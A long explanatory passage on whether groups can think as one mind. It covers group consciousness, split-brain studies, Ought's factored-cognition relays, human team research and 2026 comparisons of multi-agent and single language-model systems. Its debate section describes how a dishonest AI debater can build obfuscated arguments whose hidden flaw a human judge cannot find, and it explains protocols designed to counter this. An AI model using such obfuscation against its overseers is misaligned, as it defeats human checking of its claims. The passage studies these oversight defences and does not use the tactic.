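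In 1978 Block imagined the people of China running an artificial body. Satellites display the whole system's state. Each person follows one simple rule: when a particular state is on display and a particular input arrives, they give a certain output and change the display. With the right rules, the body would behave exactly like a human being. According to functionalism, the nation would then have a mind of its own, but Block thought it absurd that the nation could feel anything.

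It is hard to tell why people doubt that the nation is conscious. As Roelofs points out, they may think that whoever assigned the rules did the thinking, as with the machine that stores conversations. Or they may be unable to accept that one conscious being could consist of others.

Changing the example helps to separate these explanations. Block also considered a system of people organised to match everything psychologists could discover about the human mind. He found it more plausible that this system has beliefs and memories, but was about as doubtful as before that it feels anything. The philosopher David Barnett went further and imagined shrinking Descartes and Hobbes, training each to do exactly what one half of a person's brain does, and putting them into that person's head. The person would behave as before, but Barnett still finds it absurd to suppose that the pair is a conscious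 being. He thinks we naturally conceive of conscious beings as having no parts.

However, another of Block's examples produces the opposite reaction. Tiny aliens build spaceships that behave exactly like particles of ordinary matter. A traveller eats, drinks and breathes this matter for years, until it makes up the traveller's whole body. Most people find it hard to believe that the traveller would gradually lose consciousness, even though the body now contains huge numbers of thinking beings. If intuitions change this much with the way a story is told, they are weak evidence about groups.

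### Is the United States conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that materialists, who believe that everything about the mind depends on matter and its organisation, should take group consciousness seriously. The argument of Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, has these steps:

1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require great intelligence.
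2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious even if their bodies were very different from ours.
3. This should include aliens whose parts are spread out in space. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a squid-like creature whose thinking takes place in detachable limbs that communicate by flashes of light.
4. The United States, considered as a thing with people among its parts, meets the same standards. It pursues goals, responds to its surroundings, processes information in complex ways, monitors itself and issues reports on its own condition.
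5. So the United States is probably conscious too.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, left open whether to accept this conclusion or reject materialism. Readers could also look for a good reason to accept materialism without the conclusion, or become more sceptical of this style of metaphysics.

The fourth step seems the most open to doubt. When the government publishes a report on the economy, the people who wrote it understand what it says, but there may be no further understanding that belongs to the government itself. To justify this distinction between members and group, the philosopher François Kammerer proposes in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) that a group can't be conscious if its conscious members stand in a certain kind of functional relation to the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel objects in *Is the United States Phenomenally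 Conscious?* that it isn't clear whether this principle rules out consciousness in the groups that actually exist. The principle would also make a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members' heads, and it looks invented for the purpose.

Even if Schwitzgebel is right, the United States would count as conscious by standards that a rabbit can meet, so it could have experiences of its own and still be worse at physics than one of its physicists.

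### Can one subject consist of others?

Anyone who thinks conscious members could together make up a conscious group still has to answer James's argument. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, who has defended this possibility at length, replies by questioning two assumptions.

Experiences are usually thought to be private, in the sense that nobody else can have mine. On that view, if my parts count as somebody else, their experiences can't be mine. In *1. Why Think About Composite Subjectivity?*, Roelofs suggests that my experiences are private only from subjects entirely separate from me. The same experience could then belong both to me and to a part of me, such as half of my brain.

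The other assumption is that the relations that unify a mind can hold only within a single subject. Roelofs thinks they can also hold between subjects. According to Roelofs's thesis, each experience in a unified mind includes an indication of the others, somewhat as seeing the front of a house includes a sense that it has a back.

This suggests a different reading of the twelve men. If a man thinks only of the word "river", nothing in his thought indicates that there are eleven others. Someone who understands the sentence thinks of "river" as part of it. James may be right that twelve thoughts of isolated words never make up a thought of the sentence, however close together the men stand, but it doesn't follow that twelve thoughts of words as parts of the sentence couldn't.

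On one version of the view, Roelofs accepts that if two people hear the same talk and one is excited while the other is bored, any whole that contains them both has both experiences, though only in a minimal sense. To have an experience fully, a subject must be able to report it, connect it with its other experiences and let it guide its behaviour as a whole. A lecture audience can't do this, and Roelofs thinks human beings probably aren't currently related in the richer ways that would unify them.

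So Roelofs's defence allows for group subjects but does not imply that they are common. Siddharth (2024) disputes even this limited claim in *Are composite subjects possible?*, arguing that proposals of this type are either trivial or assume what they are meant to show. The comparison with seeing a house is open to this criticism because we understand it from cases where one person has all the experiences.

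### Cutting the connection

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. James had already argued in 1890 that the effects of cutting nerve connections count against the theory of tiny feelings, because if feelings could combine by themselves, cutting the nerves should not affect them.

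Starting in the early 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested patients who had had this operation. A patient looked at a point in the middle of a screen while words or pictures appeared for about a tenth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move. Whatever appears to the left of the point goes to the right half of the brain, and whatever appears to the right goes to the left half. In most people only the left half can speak, and each half mainly controls the opposite hand.

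In one experiment the word "heart" appeared with "he" to the left of the point and "art" to the right. The patients said they had seen "art". When asked to point with the left hand to the word they had seen, they chose a card with "he". As in James's example, no part of the patient seemed to be aware of the whole word. Touch gave similar results. Patients typically can't name an object they feel only with the left hand, but UC Santa Barbara describes a patient who holds a comb in that hand and, when asked to use the object, runs it through their hair. Sperry concluded that the operation had left two separate streams of consciousness.

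Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2017. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients could tell whether something had appeared anywhere on the screen, and they identified its position, shape or orientation much better than chance. It made no difference whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. But they couldn't compare two items on opposite sides of the screen. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness.

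Critics had other explanations. Michael Corballis and colleagues pointed to deeper nerve pathways in the brain that surgeons leave intact. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues argued that each half has some control over the hand on its own side, and that the halves may signal to each other through the body. Gazzaniga had seen such signaling in the 1960s. When a red or green light appeared on the left, the speaking half of the brain didn't see it and had to guess the color. If the guess was wrong, the other half heard it and made the patient frown or shake their head. This gave the speaking half a single bit of information, which was enough for the patient to correct the answer.

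In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned adults after the connection between the two halves of their brains had been partly or completely cut. They measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different areas rises and falls together. After complete cuts, the usual coordination between the two halves had largely broken down. In the two patients with partial cuts, it was nearly the same as in healthy people, as PsyPost's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* reports. One of these patients had only about a centimetre left of the connection, which is normally about ten centimetres long.

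In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested a patient whose corpus callosum had been cut except for a centimetre at the back. On the classical view, different parts of the corpus callosum carry different kinds of information, and the remaining part would mainly have served vision. The researchers therefore expected the patient to fail some tests and not others. But on vision, touch, spatial and language tests, the patient performed as if the whole corpus callosum were intact, while patients with complete cuts showed the familiar deficits.

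The result depends heavily on one patient. Coordinated activity also doesn't prove that two brain areas communicate, since two strangers watching the same film will have similar brain activity at the same moments. The behavioural tests are therefore an important addition to the scans. Some networks for sensation and movement also appeared to stay coordinated after complete cuts, according to a conference abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. The follow-up it describes scanned eight patients, six with complete cuts, at rest and during 15 minutes of a film, to find out how far shared input can make unconnected areas look connected.

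A brain can do without most of the main connection between its hemispheres, which is encouraging for groups. But the remaining part was still very large by the standards of human communication. If fibres were evenly spread, a tenth of the corpus callosum would contain 20 million of them. Even if each carried only one bit a second, together they would carry about half a million times as much as speech, which conveys roughly 40 bits a second. The brain may also have had time to reorganise itself around the remaining connection.

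### One mind, two minds or something in between

Split-brain patients also make it hard to say what counts as a single subject. *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* suggests treating the number of minds like the number of brains. We can call a divided brain one damaged brain or two smaller ones, and no further fact makes either description the correct one. Perhaps both halves are conscious and the whole brain is too, but its consciousness is less unified than usual.

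The opposite view is that there is always a definite answer. Integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts work as an integrated whole. According to Roelofs, the theory also implies that a system isn't conscious if it contains a more integrated system, or belongs to a larger one that is at least as integrated. So if surgeons cut the corpus callosum one fibre at a time, one mind could suddenly become two when the halves became more integrated than the whole. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Christof Koch presents split-brain patients as evidence for a prediction of the theory.

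The finding that a small remnant is enough fits the idea of a sudden change, but it also fits the simpler idea that the corpus callosum has far more capacity than it needs. Results from a few patients can't settle which idea is right.

The theory would rule out group consciousness as long as each person's brain is more integrated than the group. It also oddly implies that people could stop being individually conscious if they formed a group that was integrated enough. The notes and messages that connect people in HCH might be too narrow a connection for that to happen.

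### From one subject to good answers

These arguments mainly concern whether a group can be one subject. The Chinese room also concerns understanding, but Searle assumes from the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and Block assumes that the nation behaves like a person. To conclude that groups must give worse answers than a single mind, one needs a further premise:

*Some tasks can be done well only if one subject is aware of all the relevant material at once.*

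In a passage that James quotes, Brentano gives an example that seems to support the view that thinking needs a single subject. A blind man who hears and a deaf man who sees can't compare sounds with colours, even if they live together or are Siamese twins. Brentano was right that neither man experiences both, but together they can find out whether a flash and a bang happened at the same moment. Each man presses a button when he notices something, and a lamp lights up only if both press together. It is much less clear what the men would have to report to answer some questions about how a colour and a sound resemble each other.

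The patients' inability to compare the two sides of a screen doesn't establish the premise. The operation may have divided their consciousness, but it certainly reduced the flow of information between the halves of their brains, and that alone could explain the failure. If Pinto and colleagues are right, the patients still have one consciousness and fail anyway, so being one subject doesn't make up for the missing information. If the critics are right, a frown can help the two halves produce a correct answer without making them one subject.

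A group would be evidence for the premise only if its members exchanged all the information a task requires, followed a good procedure and still failed because no single subject was aware of the whole. None of these arguments or experiments provides such a case. If thinking is a computation, no such case is possible with unlimited time and messages, because a group could then carry out any computation.

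A weaker but more plausible premise is that having everything in one mind may be by far the most efficient way to bring related ideas together. The half of the brain that saw the light could correct a guess between two colours with one frown. With a thousand possible colours, the same method could take hundreds of guesses, while an intact brain would need only one look.

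## What happened when groups of people tried it?

In the autumn of 2018, Ought began to test how much a group loses when no member has the whole problem in mind. It ran a relay in which programmers had ten minutes each to work on problems that would take one programmer 20 to 90 minutes alone.

### Ten minutes each

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both some mathematics and a working program. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are 190,569,291, too many to list by hand. The first player in a chain saw only the problem. They wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor, and left after ten minutes. The next player took over both, and so on until somebody got an answer the website accepted.

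In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, and 25 of these had chains of more than five people. After 48 hours of work, they had solved four.

Spread evenly, 48 hours comes to 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one player would have needed. If the handoffs hadn't hindered the group, it should have solved many more than four problems. But a group that needed three times as long as one person would also have run out of time on most problems, so the low score doesn't show that longer chains would have failed.

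The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. They had to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, as they do in 45656. Their program recorded the digits it had used, but a bug in one line left out the first digit, so it would miss 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the start. No player had time to check the whole program in ten minutes. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it is probably why they didn't get the right answer. On another problem, the group came within 0.00000001 of the right answer after 13 attempts, but that didn't count as a solution.

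Players got furthest when the notes contained a clear next step. One player remembered a problem about primes where the next step in the notes was to find a fast way to test whether a number is prime. That was a self-contained subtask, which a player could finish in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. At other times the same player opened ten pages of notes about everything people had tried, and spent the whole turn reading. Some players used their turns just to tidy up. But finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code, and the players had no way to turn that into a self-contained subtask.

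Ought (2018) also found that it helped when players wrote tests for the finished parts and kept a task list. Most people needed several turns to learn that they should make things easier for the next player instead of getting as far as possible themselves. Similarly, in the theorem about a line of agents with weak clues, the line learned only if some members gave up their own best answer to help later ones.

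Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at this kind of problem than one person working alone. It did not draw a firmer comparison because the experiment had no control group of solo players, most players had little practice, and some could not have solved these problems even with unlimited time.

A participant gave Wentworth a harsher account. The notes were mostly useless, people kept repeating each other's work, and eventually somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Supposedly it was usually the same person. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked in a company would expect this. The account can't describe every problem, because on at least one in Ought's records, players built quickly on each other's work and reached the right answer.

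Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that one hard problem would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take one person, which would mean over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 turns. Shah thought problems of about 45 minutes were much more feasible, though the fifth player might simply work out the answer and ignore the first four. Wentworth's informant described something very close to this. The sceptic and the optimist had both expected roughly this result, so neither had much reason to change their mind about HCH.

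### Trees of questions

In the same months, Ought tried the branching arrangement, in which members answer questions by asking further questions. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. In most sessions, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, with about 90 seconds for each piece of work.

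According to Ought, a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, or about 12 times as long, so the group finished only a few. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought also decided that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and replaced it with a limit on how much each member could read and write, for example 400 characters.

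Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, had a much easier time evaluating expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The rules for doing this were already known, whereas nobody has a comparable set for understanding a passage of prose. Elkins used a question-answering system that stored each human reply and reused it whenever the same situation came up. After Elkins had worked through two short expressions, the system could evaluate any other expression without help.

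In 2019 Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and asked them to judge answers instead. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree, and that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the critic's review. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between the experts' two replies in the same way. The experts could not invent quotations.

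The trees still grew too large. One ran for more than two months without producing an answer, although 22 people worked on 42 sub-questions in 195 turns. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but most of the strategies they found were too specific to album reviews and the rules of the game. So Ought decided that its own staff would have to design the strategies. It said it had not yet shown that the approach worked reliably.

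### One step at a time

The next experiment gave the judges a finished argument. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and make a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then defended the claim with a few sub-claims, each supported by quotations, and a second expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The argument failed if the judges rejected any step.

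Judges who saw only the claim guessed right for 20 of 51 claims, so they had no useful prior knowledge. With two-level arguments for 49 of the claims, the best settings gave this result:

| | Group accepted it | Group rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |

The group was right about 69% of the claims and accepted only one false claim. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. But Ought chose the cut-off for accepting a step after seeing the data, and another reasonable cut-off gave an accuracy of 59%. Judges also often disagreed widely about the same step.

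Some of the mistakes show why it is hard to split a text into pieces. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The critic meant immature adults, as a reader of the full review could tell from signs such as one character having graduated from college. But the signs were scattered across the review, and the second expert could not fit them into a short quotation. A judge who saw only the quotations had good reason to accept the claim.

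### A flaw nobody can find

Debate between AI systems was supposed to help here, because an opponent who knows the whole argument can point the judge to the weak step. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and shifting definitions, but found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a wrong answer with a fatal mistake that neither debater can locate.

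Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published the two factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows it isn't prime, so one half of the argument must be wrong. But to say which half, they would have to know roughly where the smaller factor lies. If they guess, the dishonest debater splits that half in the same way.

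The physics arguments worked similarly. The dishonest debater asserted a sub-claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise had about an even chance of being true. They then defended it with more sub-claims of the same kind. After enough rounds, they had either arrived at something true or collected several false assumptions, from which they could argue for almost anything without needing to know which assumptions were false.

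If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

A group that can check all 1,000 steps doesn't have this problem, and HCH has enough copies to do so. Barnes and Christiano therefore call it a "quantitative limitation", since it concerns how much work a group must do more than what the group could ever find out. But the problem removes much of the appeal of the earlier theorem, in which a weak judge settles enormous questions by following a single path. That theorem assumed debaters who always find the best move. When debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that they could have verified themselves.

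The experiments also bear on Christiano's suggestion that an expert's intuition only gets to the same conclusions as formal steps faster. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even though they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that a layperson could check. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they trust those concepts partly from experience. Even if the formal steps exist, there may be too many to check.

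### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side can win without finding the mistake:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
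4. They continue with that sub-claim until what remains is simple enough for a human to judge.

Alice gains points when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named. Suppose she offers four sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice can only guess where he is wrong, so on average she gains almost nothing from her obfuscated argument.

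Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable estimates using little more computation than Alice, as long as she makes only a few sub-claims at a time. The bound on his effort includes a factor of 8^*q* for *q* sub-claims, which is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice has to meet two conditions. She must be able to answer every sub-claim herself, and her argument must be stable. If each sub-claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

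chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × ε,

where *ρ* is a fixed and preferably small number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives *ρ* = 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 1,000. If an honest Alice has only fragile arguments of that sort, she loses. The protocol then rejects a true claim, but it doesn't accept a false one.

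In an early version, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 version corrects the error. Barnes admired the work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of the problem, because the honest arguments in the original examples were often long and fragile too.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kind of question. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim to examine. Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support her, and puts the share at two-thirds. If most don't, then at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support her, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of exposing her by picking one at random. Ten tries raise this to 94%. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single bad one would overturn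 the majority, so Bob can object that the claim is too fragile.

With *d* levels of sub-claims, Bob needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* tries. For *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000, whereas a full tree with 99 sub-claims at each step would have 9.5 billion branches. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a black box to query. So a group can check an argument in relatively few tries if the argument rests on plenty of overlapping evidence. Nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments.

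### Do groups beat their best members?

Psychologists have mostly studied an easier case, groups in which everyone sees the whole problem and can talk freely. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) gave 760 students a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9. In each round, the students could propose a sum such as A + D and see the answer in letters, then guess one letter's digit and learn whether they were right. They had to crack the code in as few rounds as possible.

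Groups of three, four and five needed fewer rounds than the best of the same number of people working alone. The groups came up with more complicated sums, which revealed more at once. Pairs did only about as well as the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. However, the study counted rounds, and each round uses the time of everyone in the group.

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had 1,200 participants assign students to rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and some students were not allowed to live together or next door to each other. The researchers made the task more complex by adding students, rooms and restrictions. Everyone first worked alone, and then either alone again or in a group.

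On complex versions of the task, but not simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. Efficiency here means solution quality divided by time taken, so it doesn't account for the number of people working. Groups also tried more solutions, and a wider range of them, but the highest-scoring individuals found solutions at least as good.

In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration in performing complex tasks*, Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2023) had people identify animals in wildlife photographs, first alone and then in pairs. In most situations the pairs did no better than individuals. People lost more speed and efficiency getting used to a partner than they gained from the partner's help, even when the partner was well trained. A second trained person improved accuracy only on the most complex tasks.

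The two studies may differ partly because a room assignment has a score. Group members can use the score to recognize an improvement, whereas two people who disagree about a blurry antelope have to settle it by discussion. Older research is just as mixed. *The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, cites a 1940 study by Husband which found that groups were better at puzzles requiring originality and insight but not at routine ones.

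Vélez, Christian and colleagues (2023), in *How do Humans Overcome Individual Computational Limitations by Working Together?*, suggest that working together is generally worthwhile when the extra computing power outweighs the problems of coordination. They also describe a group whose members need very little computing power or coordination. Each person holds a single hypothesis. Each member of the next generation sees some evidence, asks people from the previous generation at random until one has a hypothesis that fits it, and adopts that hypothesis. In an infinitely large population, the share of people holding each hypothesis equals the probability that a perfect reasoner would give it. But members of this group only copy hypotheses, so if nobody in the first generation thought of curved spacetime, for example, nobody in a later generation will.

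### The World against Kasparov

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game on the internet against everyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had a day per move, and the World team played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

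This was a remarkable performance for such a large group of mostly ordinary players, but it depended on more than voting. Four young players advised the voters. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the best analysis from the public forum, checked it with strong players and published her recommendations. The voters followed her recommendations for about 40 moves in a row. Near the end, one of them arrived too late, and the voters chose a weaker move.

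Krush alone would have had little chance against Kasparov, so the group added a great deal. But she followed the game for four months and knew why the World had made each earlier move. Nobody in a relay of strangers with ten minutes each would have had that knowledge.

### Polymath

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether many people could prove a theorem together on a blog. His rules closely resembled factored cognition. Ideally, the group would solve the problem with "no single individual having to think all that hard", so people were to post quick reactions rather than go away to polish their ideas.

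In the first project, called Polymath, a group looked for a new proof of a theorem about a kind of tic-tac-toe. On a board with enough dimensions, anyone who fills even 1% of the squares must complete a line somewhere. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 using advanced tools, but Gowers wanted an elementary proof. After 37 days he announced that the group had probably succeeded. By then, 27 people had written about 800 comments, totaling 170,000 words.

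Reading all of that takes more than 11 hours. One of Ought's relay players could have read about 1.5% of it in ten minutes. The contributors to Polymath could follow the discussion for weeks, remember what had failed and choose the parts that suited them. They included Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medalists. Although each comment was a small piece of thought, the contributors were not limited agents in time, memory or understanding.

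A later Polymath project divided its work more cleanly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, and the project set out to reduce that figure. Its members worked on three connected tasks:

- Some improved the estimates of how evenly primes are spread.
- Others used those estimates to reduce the size of the set of numbers that the proof needed.
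- Others looked for the narrowest possible set of that size, whose width gave the new limit.

Each task needed little more than a number from the one before, so people could search for narrow sets without mastering the estimates. Within months the group had reduced the set from 3.5 million numbers to 632, and the limit from 70 million to 4,680. Then James Maynard, working alone, found a different method that lowered the limit to 600. Tao independently discovered much the same method. The project adopted it and lowered the limit to 246.

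## Do teams of language models beat a single model on the same budget?

With language models, it is easy to compare a group with a single agent on an equal budget, meaning the same total computation. Researchers can start any number of identical copies and limit how much each one reads and writes. They usually measure the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Nobody can make the same comparison for Polymath, which would mean rerunning it with one mathematician who gets as many hours as all its contributors put together.

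But these copies are poor stand-ins for Yudkowsky's one-day agents. Every member has already learned calculus in training, so the experiments mostly limit time and memory, not understanding. Most test questions are also short enough for one model to read in full and answer within minutes, so it has few limitations for a group to overcome. And the single agent is one copy with a larger budget, far from a mind with unlimited time.

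### A summary can't add information

In April, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argued that a single agent should normally win on an equal budget. They rely on the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M a message that one member writes after reading C. The next member sees only M. Since M can depend on Y only through C,

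I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any.

At its best, the single agent makes no more mistakes than the second member, because it can write M itself and then apply whatever method the second member uses to guess Y from M. It may make far fewer. If C settles which of four equally likely options is right, and M only narrows them down to two, the single agent can always be right, while the second member is right half the time.

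But the theorem assumes an ideal reader who draws every possible conclusion from a text. For that reader, the number RSA-2048 already contains complete information about its two prime factors. A message listing the factors would add no information, but it would save a real reader an enormous calculation. So the theorem doesn't settle which arrangement makes the best use of a limited amount of thinking. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves a similar theorem in *PACE* and concludes that only experiments can answer that question.

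Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up when the single agent makes poor use of what it has read, for example because the text is long or full of errors. They also expect this when the group uses more computation.

Their experiments used questions that require several facts in a row, such as where the founder of the company that made a certain product was born. Each system had the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. In the relay, a planner split the question into steps, members worked through them in turn, and a last member combined the results. In the debate, two members answered separately and criticised each other before a last member decided. These are the averages over two sets of questions and four models (Qwen3-30B, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro):

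| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Relay | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because no system can reason usefully in 100 tokens. From 500 tokens on, the single agent leads, but its lead over debate shrinks to less than one percentage point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate scored higher than the single agent on the harder set of questions at 5,000 tokens, 47.0% to 41.9%. Asking the single agent to consider the question more carefully before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

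The relay's mistakes look much like those of Ought's programmers. On the harder questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the relay wrong in 124 cases, while the reverse was true in 72. The relay mentioned about twice as many people, places and things in its reasoning as the single agent did. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often the relay drifted away from the question. In 23 cases, a member of the relay wrote down the right answer, but the relay's final answer was wrong.

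Tran and Kiela tested the first of their two conditions by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B had to read. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the relay was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics still left the single agent ahead.

### Equal budgets, different opponents

Other experiments from 2026 had mixed results. In May, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reported that groups did better than a single model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In September, *At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reported no real difference on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. In October, agents in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) kept the running balance of an account, and the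 group did clearly better. In November, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a smaller model on MMLU-Pro, and the group did slightly worse.

| Study | Task and model | Opponent | Group | What was equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wunderlich and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7% (copies vote) | 70.0% (debate), 71.4% (mixture of agents) | Estimated computing time, roughly |
| Dylan and colleagues | ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% (single agent) | 76.9% | Model calls spent on improving the instructions |
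| Dylan and colleagues | ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9% (single agent) | 73.9% | Practice attempts; the group had two to three times the computation |
| Anchan and Sen | 50 transactions, gpt-oss-20b | 4% (single agent) | 18% | Token allowance per step |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% (copies vote) | 56.7% (debate) | Tokens, though the voters used fewer |

Studies disagree partly because they compare teams with different baselines. Both MMLU-Pro studies use copies of a model that answer independently and then vote, which is itself a group whose members don't talk. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore found that exchanging answers can beat voting, but not that it can beat one agent that thinks for a long time. They did test an agent that kept revising its own answer, and it did worse than one that answered once (64.3%). But the model they used, Llama 3.1, is not one of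 the newer models trained to reason at length.

In their most successful arrangement, a mixture of agents, five copies answer the question. Each copy in the next layer reads all the answers and writes a better one, and in the fourth layer a single copy writes the final answer. This beat voting by 2.7 percentage points. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried a two-layer version on the same exam with the smaller Llama model, it scored 7.2 points lower than voting. Perhaps the smaller model is too weak to merge several answers into a better one, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

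Many published successes compare the group with an even weaker baseline, a model that answers just once. A group of five that talks for three rounds does about 15 times as much work, so its lead may come entirely from the extra work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked this in nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a group beat a single answer, the lead disappeared when the same model answered several times and voted.

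In every study but the one by Wunderlich and colleagues, groups did worse on average than voting copies or opponents with the same budget. However, six of the nine studies set out to test claims about groups sceptically, so they are not a fair sample of the field.

Budgets can also be equal in training but unequal in use. Dylan and colleagues built a group from a planner, an executor and a critic that steps in when the executor gets stuck. A program then improved their instructions by trial and error. In the first comparison, the group and a single agent could use the same number of model calls for this training. On new tasks, the group used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, but the group succeeded on only two more of the 134 tasks. In the second comparison, the group also got extra calls during training and only tied with the single agent. The program left the planner's and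 critic's instructions empty, so nearly all of the improvement came from the executor, which the single agent also has.

The third difference is the task. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared up to 260 set-ups. According to Anchan and Sen, the study found gains on some kinds of task and losses of up to 70% on planning tasks that have to be done in sequence. Adding agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. But the study's formula for predicting when groups help explained only 37% of the variation in cases that weren't used to fit it.

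### When a handoff pays

Anchan and Sen attribute much of this disagreement to two problems. A single agent has to keep everything it has read so far in its input, and models make more mistakes as their input gets longer. A team that passes the work from one fresh agent to the next avoids this problem but loses some information at each handoff.

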